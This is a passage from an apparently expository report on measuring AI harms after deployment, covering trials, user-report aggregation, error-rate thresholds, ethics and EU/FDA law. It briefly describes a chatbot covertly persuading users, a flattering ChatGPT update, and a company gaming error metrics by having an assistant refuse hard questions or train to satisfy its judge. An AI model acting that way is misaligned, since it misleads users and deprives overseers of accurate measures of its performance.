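*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger experiments on how regular chatbot use affects people. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). They measured loneliness and how much people socialised before and after the experiment. They also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

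In the most quoted result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the experiment didn't randomise how long they used it. Participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. To test whether long use causes loneliness, a deployer would have to vary how long people use the chatbot, for example by showing a random half of its users a reminder to stop.

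The randomised comparisons found only small differences. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people assigned personal topics finished about 0.03 points higher than those who could choose their topics, while both voice groups finished 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than the text group. People assigned personal topics were also slightly less dependent on the chatbot, which suggests that confiding in one has mixed effects.

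Even these comparisons are weakened by adjusting for time spent, because the version itself affected that time. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes may be more unusual than someone who talks to an engaging voice for ten minutes, so comparing the two partly undoes the randomisation.

In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly overall, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, however, and the team acknowledges that holidays or the season could explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids this problem by assigning some people to Replika, a companion chatbot, and others to word games. The games take up time and attention without offering company, so they make a fairer comparison than doing nothing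 would.

An average rise of 0.03 points in loneliness could mean that everyone became very slightly lonelier, or that scores rose by a whole point for 3% of people and didn't change for the rest. With about 110 people in each of the nine groups, 3% is about three people per group, so researchers could hardly distinguish the two cases with an experiment of this size.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

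Some writers on diffuse harm expect small nudges to compound over many conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested one version of that idea. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without saying it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

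Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they require participants to sit through a persuasive conversation that users of a real chatbot could avoid.

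The nudges plainly didn't add up to anything near the effect of one open argument. But people may seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, and a product that argued about a topic they raised every day might have had more effect. The estimate of 0.034 is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would give an interval of about ±0.085, though adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it. The true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

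If an effect of one point held for 100 million users, a million of them would answer the question differently. In the experiment, though, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so shifts among supporters and opponents would partly cancel out. A company trying to influence a vote would push everyone in the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out.

### An AI tutor at the University of Maryland

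The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. In the autumn of 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant, which was based on GPT-4o, to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Where instructors taught the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without. Their participation in online coursework, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p < 0.10).

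Incident reports miss this kind of harm because a student with a slightly lower grade can't know what it would have been without the tutor, and each answer the tutor gave may have been correct. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The tutor may have replaced effort that students would otherwise have made.

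Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, doubts this explanation because only about 15% of students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If using the tutor caused the whole fall of 0.37 standard deviations, users would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations each, enough to drop an average student below 99% of the class. Access could have lowered grades in other ways, such as by leading instructors to give less help, but the trial offers little direct evidence for that.

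Chance is another possible explanation, since the trial included 2,379 students but randomised only 30 instructors. Instructors differ in how strictly they mark and how much online work they set, so grades within a class tend to be similar. With about 79 students per instructor and a within-class correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 8.8, which means the 2,379 students provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. In a simple comparison, the margin of error would grow from ±0.08 to ±0.24. Comparing instructors of the same course removes some of this variation, but a few strict markers in one group could still skew the result.

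The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades, but better evidence that students largely ignored this one, which was useful to know before a university-wide launch. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools improved learning among 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes, where the instructors had designed the tools for their own courses. At Maryland, only two instructors had the assistant set at the end of term to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Results for one product may be a poor guide to another, so a deployer needs to test its own.

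Experiments can also show whether some groups are harmed more than others, which deployers would otherwise have to infer from individual reports. Liu and colleagues estimated that students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as other students. Splitting 30 instructors' students into smaller groups makes the estimates even less certain, so this result justifies another trial more than it justifies action.

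### Sameness across users

Some effects show up only when researchers compare groups of people, and following one person would miss them, even over years. Doshi and Hauser found one such effect in an experiment in which nearly 300 people each wrote a story of about eight sentences, either without help, with one idea from a language model or with up to five. Stories within the groups that got ideas resembled one another more closely than stories within the group that didn't. Because the researchers assigned writers to the groups at random, differences in the writers' tastes or talent couldn't easily explain the result.

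A deployer could do the same by switching off writing suggestions for a random group of users and comparing the similarity of texts in the two groups. It should give both groups the same task and compare texts of similar length, since length alone can make texts seem similar. A hundred texts make 4,950 pairs, but each text appears in 99 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow, which is a version of the design effect. The usual remedy is to redraw the sample of writers many times by computer and measure how much the average similarity varies.

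Such an experiment can't capture how a style spreads. The writers worked alone, but people ordinarily read each other's emails and reviews and may pick up phrases from a model they have never used. The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the same model, so the effect may be larger in a group where everyone was given the model's ideas than in a population where a fifth of people get them.

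### Spillover, cost and privacy

The spread of style is an example of spillover, in which the treatment given to one group reaches the other. Spillover usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. If the true effect is 0.10 and the comparison group gets 40% of it through friends or a rival product, the measured effect will be 0.06. For example, students at Maryland without the assistant could still open ChatGPT in another window.

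Randomising whole schools, companies or towns reduces spillover, because people mostly influence others in their own group. But the design effect then applies again. With 100 companies of 200 people each and a correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes within a company, the 20,000 participants give about as much statistical precision as 1,800 people randomised individually.

These methods are also slow and expensive. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about 2,400 hours talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within four days of releasing it, so an eight-week experiment would have finished too late to stop it. Models also change quickly, and OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-4o by the time the Maryland results came out. Panels and holdouts make sense for slow effects that are likely to outlast a particular model, such as dependence or a loss of skill,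 while daily samples are better for detecting a bad release.

Consent is hardest to obtain when the harm depends on people not knowing about it. If participants are warned that a chatbot will argue with them, the study no longer tests covert persuasion. Researchers can ask for general consent and explain the details afterwards, but a company that secretly manipulated its customers to see whether the manipulation worked would be causing the harm it wanted to measure. A company can often avoid this by testing a remedy. If it suspects that its assistant flatters people, it can give a random group of users a less flattering version and see whether they do better than the rest. It should decide in advance what result would end the experiment, so that the other users don't wait longer than necessary for the improvement.

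Following people over time also creates a sensitive record. A year of someone's conversations can reveal an illness, a debt or an affair, even without their name. Bejar says it is misleading for Meta to claim that privacy prevents it from working with outside experts, because Facebook used to work with them under its own security rules. This argument is fair for surveys and anonymised findings, but weaker for full transcripts of conversations with an assistant.

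In a more modest arrangement, an LLM judge would label each conversation as it ends, and the deployer would keep only a monthly count of the results for each user. These counts would be enough to estimate ρ and to find out whether 1% of users or nearly all of them encounter an error in a year. But if the deployer later discovered that the judge had been wrong, it would have no conversations left to relabel.

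## Finding patterns in many individual reports

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in an AI-written note will probably correct it and see the next patient. If the doctor also sends the hospital a comment, it will look like a complaint about a single mistake. But if twenty other doctors have sent similar comments about the same system, the hospital has a good reason to investigate.

Most people don't report errors this small, so the number of reports can't give the error rate. Reports may still show what kinds of errors a system makes and whom they affect, if somebody collects the reports about that system and analyses them together. Much of the research on this idea has the same lead author, Jessica Dai of the University of California, Berkeley.

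### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences with it. An administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive to learn how the system behaves. Certain results then lead to action, such as a return to an earlier model. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

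A company that collects reports about its own product knows when it changed the model and can fix what it finds, but it can also ignore the results. An outside organisation can apply public or legal pressure, but it knows little beyond what people send it. In 2020 and 2021, for example, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) argues that a reporting system for AI must align the incentives of those involved, scale efficiently and connect to government systems.

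Unlike such a scheme, the AI Incident Database covers every AI system and consists mostly of news events. One entry concerns New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software. The complaint was about the use itself, so the entry doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes. The database's entries are also hard to add up. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model count the cases of harm in the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. The total was between 10,014 and 110,025, because two entries each covered a large number of users or chatbot characters.

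Even a large collection of reports about specific companies may achieve little unless somebody looks for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted. By contrast, the officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several this way.

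### Groups that send more than their share

One useful pattern is that a group of users sends more reports than its size would suggest. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for this, based on the relation

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm, divided by the average for all users. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group sends per harmful event, again divided by the average.

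Suppose Portuguese speakers are 20% of an assistant's users but send 35% of the reports about it, which is 1.75 times their share. Either the assistant harms them more often or they report harm more readily. If they send at most 25% more reports per harmful event than the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, so the assistant harms them at least 40% more often than average.

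The test flags a group whose share of reports exceeds β times its share of users. If the group's relative reporting is at most b, its relative risk is at least β/b. The conclusion depends heavily on b, which can't be determined from the reports alone. If b were 1.75, the same figures would be consistent with no extra risk.

The administrator can check for a pattern after every report with the same kind of bets that can detect a rise in an error rate. Here, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above the limit. For the Portuguese speakers, a β of 1.2 puts the limit at 24%. With moderate stakes, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.38, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.88. These bets are fair if the group's true share is exactly 24%. The actual method adjusts the stakes after each report so that the money grows quickly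 when the group's share is over the limit.

To limit false alarms across many groups, the method divides the permitted risk equally among them (a Bonferroni correction). If the administrator accepts a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the gambler has to reach $10 with one group, and each gambler has to reach $290 with 29 groups. Because the money grows by multiplication, at a steady rate of growth it takes only about two and a half times as many reports to reach $290 as to reach $10.

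Dai and colleagues ran the test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β set to 3, it needed 80 and 302 reports. Studies later identified young men as the group most at risk.

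That is fast, but the test examined only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone would have had to suspect myocarditis first. Doctors began to suspect it from individual cases in early 2021. Even among unvaccinated people, myocarditis is more common in young men, so their large share of the reports could not by itself show that the vaccine was the cause.

For a harder trial, Dai and colleagues used applications to three of the largest American mortgage lenders in 2019, a year for which journalists had found racial disparities in lending. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so they simulated them from a pool of 183,000 rejected applicants. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

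| Who is most likely to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had a higher risk on average in every version, even in the last row, where the largest relative reporting of any group was 2.7 and so β/b didn't guarantee a higher risk. But the test needed the fewest reports when the reports reflected the harm least accurately, so an early alarm doesn't mean that the harm is serious. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had a true relative risk of only 1.05.

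### Comparing reports with other reports

A deployer usually knows how many of its users speak Portuguese, but drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug. Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a side effect makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. If it does, they investigate.

An outside group could compare AI assistants in the same way. For example, it might have 1,000 reports about a new assistant and 9,000 about older ones.

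| Fault | Reports: new assistant | Reports: older assistants | Proportional reporting ratio | Reporting odds ratio (95% interval) | Information component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | 30 | 90 | 3.0 | 3.1 (2.0 to 4.7) | 1.3 |
| Invented phone numbers | 1 | 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 (0.6 to 144) | 1.1 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other. Wrong dates make up 3% of the reports about the new assistant and 1% of the rest, so the ratio is 3. The reporting odds ratio divides the odds instead, (30/970) / (90/8,910), and gives nearly the same answer when a fault makes up a small share of reports. The information component compares the number of reports with the number expected if the fault were equally common in reports about every assistant:

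information component = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

Wrong dates make up 120 of all 10,000 reports, so the expected number for the new assistant is 12. The resulting value is log₂(30.5/12.5), or about 1.3, where 0 means as many reports as expected and 1 means roughly twice as many.

The measures differ most when reports are few. The proportional reporting ratio is three times as high for invented phone numbers as for wrong dates, but it is based on only two reports of invented numbers. Analysts who use this ratio therefore commonly require at least three reports as well as a ratio of 2 or more. For invented phone numbers, the interval for the odds ratio includes 1, which is also a reason for caution. The information component adds 0.5 to the observed and expected counts, which moves scores based on small counts towards zero, so wrong dates score higher.

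None of these measures estimates how likely an error is. If the new assistant made every kind of error twice as often, and reports doubled too, its proportional reporting ratio for wrong dates would still be 3. An unrelated surge of complaints can also hide a fault. If users filed another 1,000 complaints about the new assistant's usage limits, wrong dates would fall to 1.5% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 1.5, below the usual threshold, even though the assistant made as many mistakes as before.

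### Patterns in written comments

Many reports are free text, so the administrator has to work out what they have in common before counting anything. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* with comments about an AI scribe, which turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a medical note. In a large American hospital system, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and sent 467 written comments through the app. Software grouped comments with similar meanings, and the researchers set aside 77 that didn't concern safety.

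Medication errors made up the largest group, with 72 of the remaining 390 comments. They included misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. Other comments described diagnoses the scribe had invented or discussions of surgical risks it had left out. A hospital can use these findings to warn its doctors to check doses and to ask the manufacturer to fix the problem.

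Dai and colleagues stress that the comments don't reliably show how common each error is. Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent any, and one sent 151, about a third of the total. Another 67 comments formed a group about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. A sleep group still appeared when the researchers kept at most ten comments from each doctor. The 415 doctors who sent no comments may also have found errors and corrected them.

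People also describe their experiences with AI on public forums, without a company asking them to. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers used software to identify recurring topics and a sequential test to check whether a topic's frequency had risen more than 5% above its past level. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to increase after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The test could have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI released, then withdrew, an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

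That date comes from an analysis done with hindsight, in which the researchers chose by hand which topics to test. When they used the topics that the software had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, no alert occurred. An alert would have shown only that people were discussing therapy more, and a fifth of the posts about therapy alone told a personal story of ChatGPT's benefits. An alert could still have prompted OpenAI to examine the model's responses to these users.

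Trends in posts can be the opposite of trends in use. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because this use had become routine or because programmers had moved to more specialised forums. Users could similarly stop posting about a fault once they were used to it.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues made their estimates for chatbots and self-harm using a method they also apply to other harms. The analyst begins with a precise question, then estimates harm and exposure for two periods from the best evidence available. Ideally this is a direct count from an authoritative source, but it may be a combination of partial sources or a range given by experts. If the experts can't agree, or the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst declines to answer.

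Two trends determine the classification.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The paper classifies chatbots and self-harm as "mitigating" because it estimates that harm rose more slowly than exposure. The label can be misleading, since the number of harmful conversations still grew by an estimated 1.6 million.

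The classification also depends on how uncertain the estimates are. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5, and simulated the possible combinations. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. Because the results vary, the method reduces the weight on "mitigating" to 58.6% and puts 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". The factor of 2 is a rough judgement, and a factor of 4 would reduce the weight on "mitigating" to about 31%.

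The result for self-driving cars is firmer because the US government requires companies to report certain crashes. The number of reported crashes that matched the question rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the weight on "mitigating" is 91%.

In three other cases the authors declined to classify the trend: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but this is not clear evidence that the scams were becoming more successful. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation,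 and it is unclear how many complaints involved deepfakes or how many people the scammers approached. Declining to classify the trend is reasonable here, and it identifies the data that someone would need to collect.

### Silence, uneven reporting and campaigns

Analyzing reports cannot reveal a harm that nobody noticed, such as the wrong year for the Bob Marley museum. Even if readers had reported that error, the β test would have missed it unless some groups saw it more than others. The test detects unequal harm, not a high overall level of harm, and an assistant that gave everyone the wrong date equally often would leave each group with its normal share of reports.

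Differences in reporting can also hide a disparity. A group with twice the average risk that reports half as readily will send its expected share of the reports, so the test won't flag it. This could easily happen to users who aren't fluent in the language of the form or don't expect the company to listen. A deployer could estimate how readily each group reports by auditing a random sample of the outputs that group received and checking how many of the faults its users had reported. But the audit would already give the group's error rate, so the test is most useful for faults that no audit has covered.

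Reports on social media over-represent faults that make entertaining posts. In their proposal for aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, which helped the examples spread. Other serious flaws may affect only a few users, in ways that don't fit into a popular post. A form designed for reporting flaws would help, but only if people know about it and can fill it in with little effort.

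An open form is also vulnerable to campaigns like the "review bombing" of films and games, in which many people post hostile reviews at once. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that reports arrive independently. In the betting example, 18 reports in a row from Portuguese speakers would turn $1 into more than $290 and set off the alarm, even if all 18 came from friends who had agreed to complain. Dai and colleagues call attempts to game the system a serious concern but think that only a real reporting scheme can show how people would behave.

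A deployer can limit each account to one report per fault and ask for the conversation so that someone can check it. Requiring the conversation would make false reports harder, but it would also deter people who discussed private matters, and a determined campaign could still produce real examples of a rare fault. The deployer should therefore measure how common a reported fault is before acting on the number of complaints, unless the fault is dangerous enough to act on at once.

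The hospital with the AI scribe could do this by comparing a random sample of 2,000 notes with recordings of the appointments, if it has patients' permission to keep them. The 72 comments about medication amount to one for every 700 appointments. If doctors had reported every such error, the sample would contain about three. If reviewers found 40 instead, the error rate would be about 2%, and doctors would have reported only about one medication error in fourteen.

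## Deciding when a low error rate is too high

A hospital that finds medication errors in 2% of its AI-written notes still has to decide whether to keep using the AI scribe. That decision depends on how much harm the errors do and how many errors doctors make when they write the notes themselves. The hospital should also decide in advance what error rate it will tolerate and who must act if the scribe exceeds it.

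### Severity weights

A plain error rate counts a misspelled drug name and a tenfold overdose equally. A deployer can correct for this by giving each kind of error a weight:

weighted harm = sum, over all kinds of error, of (number of errors × weight)

The weights given to different errors can decide the outcome. Suppose a company that runs an assistant for tax questions is considering a new model. In this invented example, a minor error wastes about 50 cents' worth of the user's time, and a serious one makes the user miss a deadline and pay a $20 penalty. If the company counts only these costs, a serious error weighs as much as 40 minor ones. If it adds $15 for the time and worry of dealing with the penalty, a serious error weighs as much as 70.

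| Per million answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Serious errors | 500 | 600 |
| Weighted total if a serious error counts as 40 minor ones | 40,000 | 39,000 |
| Weighted total if a serious error counts as 70 minor ones | 55,000 | 57,000 |

Switching to the new model would replace 5,000 minor errors with 100 serious ones, so the company should switch if it gives a serious error less than 50 times the weight of a minor one. Weights of 40 and 70 are both reasonable, but they lead to opposite decisions. The company's staff don't have to agree on an exact weight, only on whether it is above or below 50, and they could ask users.

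The improvement is also much easier to detect than the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in minor errors, the company would have to label about 11,000 random answers from each model. To have the same chance of detecting the rise in serious errors, it would have to label about 880,000 from each. If it could afford only 20,000 labels per model, it would probably detect the fall in minor errors but miss the rise in serious ones.

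### What people would do without the AI

If doctors' own notes contain medication errors 3% of the time, withdrawing a scribe with a 2% error rate would make things worse. The harm that the scribe adds is

added harm = exposure × average severity × (error rate with the AI − error rate without it)

The hospital can estimate the second rate by having reviewers apply the same rubric to a random sample of notes that doctors wrote themselves.

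This comparison is harder for a chatbot, because people without one would ask fewer questions. Suppose someone used to look up ten things a month and got 4% of them wrong, but now asks an assistant 40 questions a month and gets 2% wrong. Their errors have doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 a month, even though the error rate has halved. They also get about 39 correct answers a month instead of about 10. Whether they are better off depends on how much the extra answers are worth.

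A deployer can justify keeping a product in use by showing that its benefits far exceed the harm from its errors, but this doesn't justify leaving the errors unfixed. If an assistant is worth $10 million a month to its users and a fault costs them $500,000, a $100,000 repair is still worthwhile. The people harmed may also not be the ones who benefit, as when a police force gains from fast face matching and someone is wrongly identified.

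### A tolerated rate and someone to enforce it

A tolerated rate is the highest error rate a deployer will accept before it has to act. The deployer can set it at the point where the errors cost as much as the remedy. Suppose an assistant gives 50 million answers a month, 1% of them wrong, and each error costs 50 cents. If returning to an earlier model would cost users $100,000 a month in lost improvements, the switch becomes worthwhile at 200,000 extra errors a month. Those errors would raise the rate by 0.4 percentage points, so the tolerated rate is 1.4%.

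Dolin and colleagues build a limit of this kind into their proposed test for medical AI. The test checks for evidence that accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ (tau), not just that it has fallen. They recommend setting τ to the smallest drop that would matter clinically.

However, a rule that requires strong evidence of a breach gives deployers a reason to measure less. If a sample of 2,000 answers has an error rate of 1.7%, the 95% interval is about 1.2% to 2.4%, so the deployer can't be confident that the true rate exceeds 1.4%. With 20,000 answers and the same error rate, the interval would be about 1.5% to 1.9%, and the deployer would have to act. For serious faults, it is safer to require the deployer to show that the whole interval is below the limit, which gives it a reason to collect more data.

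A falling error rate doesn't remove the need for a limit. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a response for each of their four trends. For example, "escalating" harm calls for urgent action, while "receding" harm may need nothing further. But an error rate that falls from 10% to 8% may still be far too high.

Deployers should set the limit before they see the results, because people who have spent months on a product will find reasons to accept 1.5%. They also need to decide who enforces it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI. He urged hospitals to settle, before they introduce an AI device, who can override it immediately, who can suspend it across a whole unit, and who decides when it is safe to use again.

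The person who decides whether an error rate is too high should preferably not be in charge of the product. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, recommends giving responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust showed why this separation matters when it kept blaming its mortality alerts on how it coded its records.

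### Whether tiny harms to different people add up

These calculations add up small losses to different people, a practice some philosophers reject. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defends taking tiny harms seriously with an example known as the harmless torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Once all have pressed, every victim is in agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer acted wrongly.

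A deployer therefore can't excuse a series of updates by pointing out that each one made no noticeable difference. But Parfit's victims end up in agony, while someone who reads a wrong museum date is only misinformed about that date. The example shows that tiny harms can add up to a grave harm for one person, but not that a million trivial harms to a million people are as bad as one grave harm.

T. M. Scanlon denies that many small harms can add up to outweigh one person's severe harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing Jones would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that the station should do it at once, however many people are watching, because a rule has to be justifiable to each person separately and no viewer's loss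 comes close to Jones's. Others, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, allow some adding up. They think many lost limbs might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

On the other side, Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that societies already accept trades of this kind. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think it is reasonable to allow faster driving, which saves each driver only a little time. A follower of Scanlon can answer that drivers share both the risk and the benefit, whereas Jones gets only the shocks.

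That answer matters for AI because users often share the risks too. In the earlier example of an assistant with two faults, each month the rare one costs five people $20,000 each and the frequent one costs a million people 50 cents each. The frequent fault causes the larger total loss, which favours fixing it, but comparing individual losses favours fixing the rare one because losing $20,000 could ruin someone.

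But some of Scanlon's followers would compare the risks each user faces before anyone is harmed. Across 50 million answers, the rare fault costs an average of 0.2 cents per answer and the frequent one costs 1 cent, so a typical user has more reason to want the frequent fault fixed. The views differ again if the grave risk falls on an identifiable group, such as people prone to delusions, who risk losing much more than other users.

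On all of these views, trivial harm still matters when no graver harm competes with it. A small harm also stops being trivial to a person who suffers it often enough. In the earlier example of ten conversations a week and a 1% error rate, suppose each error wastes ten minutes. Each user loses about 52 minutes a year if the errors are spread evenly, but if they always affect the same 1% of users, each of those users loses about 87 hours.

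Scanlon argues against combining the complaints of different people, which gives no reason to ignore those 87 hours. A deployer who accepts his argument has an even greater need to track individual users, because the total number of errors can't show whether anyone has a serious complaint.

### Ignored alarms, privacy and gaming

Constant measurement can produce more alarms than anyone will investigate. A deployer with 200 control charts might get a false alarm every two days, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. To filter out false alarms, the deployer could test a fresh random sample after each alarm. If that second test wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20, a false alarm would reach the person in charge only about once every 40 days. The second test adds a short delay, which is usually acceptable for minor errors but not for dangerous ones. A tolerated drop such as τ also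 prevents alarms about changes too small to matter.

Privacy is harder to resolve. An LLM judge that labels a user as suicidal creates sensitive information about that person, even if nobody reads the conversation. Sampling limits how many users this affects, since 2,000 answers a day is only about 0.1% of the output of an assistant that gives 50 million a month. The deployer can delete the labels after counting them, or ask users for permission and accept a less representative sample. Either choice makes mistakes harder to investigate, as Anthropic's engineers found when privacy rules slowed their search for bugs in Claude.

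Publishing an error rate also gives a company a reason to lower the rate even if the product doesn't improve. In the earlier mix of questions, 10% are hard, the error rate on those is 5.5%, and the overall rate is 1%. If the assistant starts refusing half of the hard questions, the error rate among the answers it gives falls to about 0.76%, although it has not become more accurate. A company could also narrow its definition of an error or train the model to satisfy the judge.

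Publishing the refusal rate alongside the error rate would help show whether the system was avoiding errors by refusing more requests. An outside auditor could make other kinds of gaming harder by drawing the sample and labeling it with a rubric and judge that the company hasn't used in training. Keeping the error rate secret would prevent some gaming, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had acted on it.

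### Who has reason to look

A deployer that discovers a harmful error rate may have to fix it, explain it to journalists and defend it in court. One that never measures its error rate can truthfully say it knows of no problem, and it loses few customers over errors they don't notice. Rao and colleagues list organisational incentives among the obstacles to monitoring, and they treat who should monitor and how often as unsettled.

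Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all measured and published rates that made their products look worse, and these measurements can help a company improve. But each company chose what to measure and when to publish it.

Large customers have more reason to check for errors than most developers, and more power than individual users. A hospital has to deal with the consequences when a device misreads a scan, and it can refuse to buy the device. Schabacker advises hospitals to ask whether a device's evidence comes from patients like theirs and to seek an independent assessment. A school system or government department could go further and require a monthly audit of randomly sampled outputs in its contract. People who use a free chatbot have no contract to negotiate, so the law matters more for them.

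### What the law requires in late 2026

As of December 2026, neither the EU rules on monitoring AI after release nor FDA policy on AI medical devices contains a general, explicit duty to measure or publish an error rate.

| Rules | Status | Must companies measure an error rate in real use? | Must they publish one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Not explicitly | No |
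| EU Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary | No | No |
| FDA policy on AI medical devices | Main guidance still a draft | No general duty | No |

Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, as does the duty to report serious incidents in Article 73. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers therefore cannot just wait for complaints, but the article specifies no rate, sample size or method. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could be more specific. The duty excludes sensitive operational data held by police, which might include the searches needed to measure wrongful face matches.

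Article 15 of the same law comes closer to requiring a rate. It requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and monitoring under Article 72 must check compliance with it. A provider that declared 98% accuracy would arguably have to measure it again after release. But according to Cuatrecasas, the July 2026 amendments postponed the part of the law that contains Article 15. Article 72 is in a different chapter and may formally apply already, but providers have little to check under it until the postponed requirements take effect.

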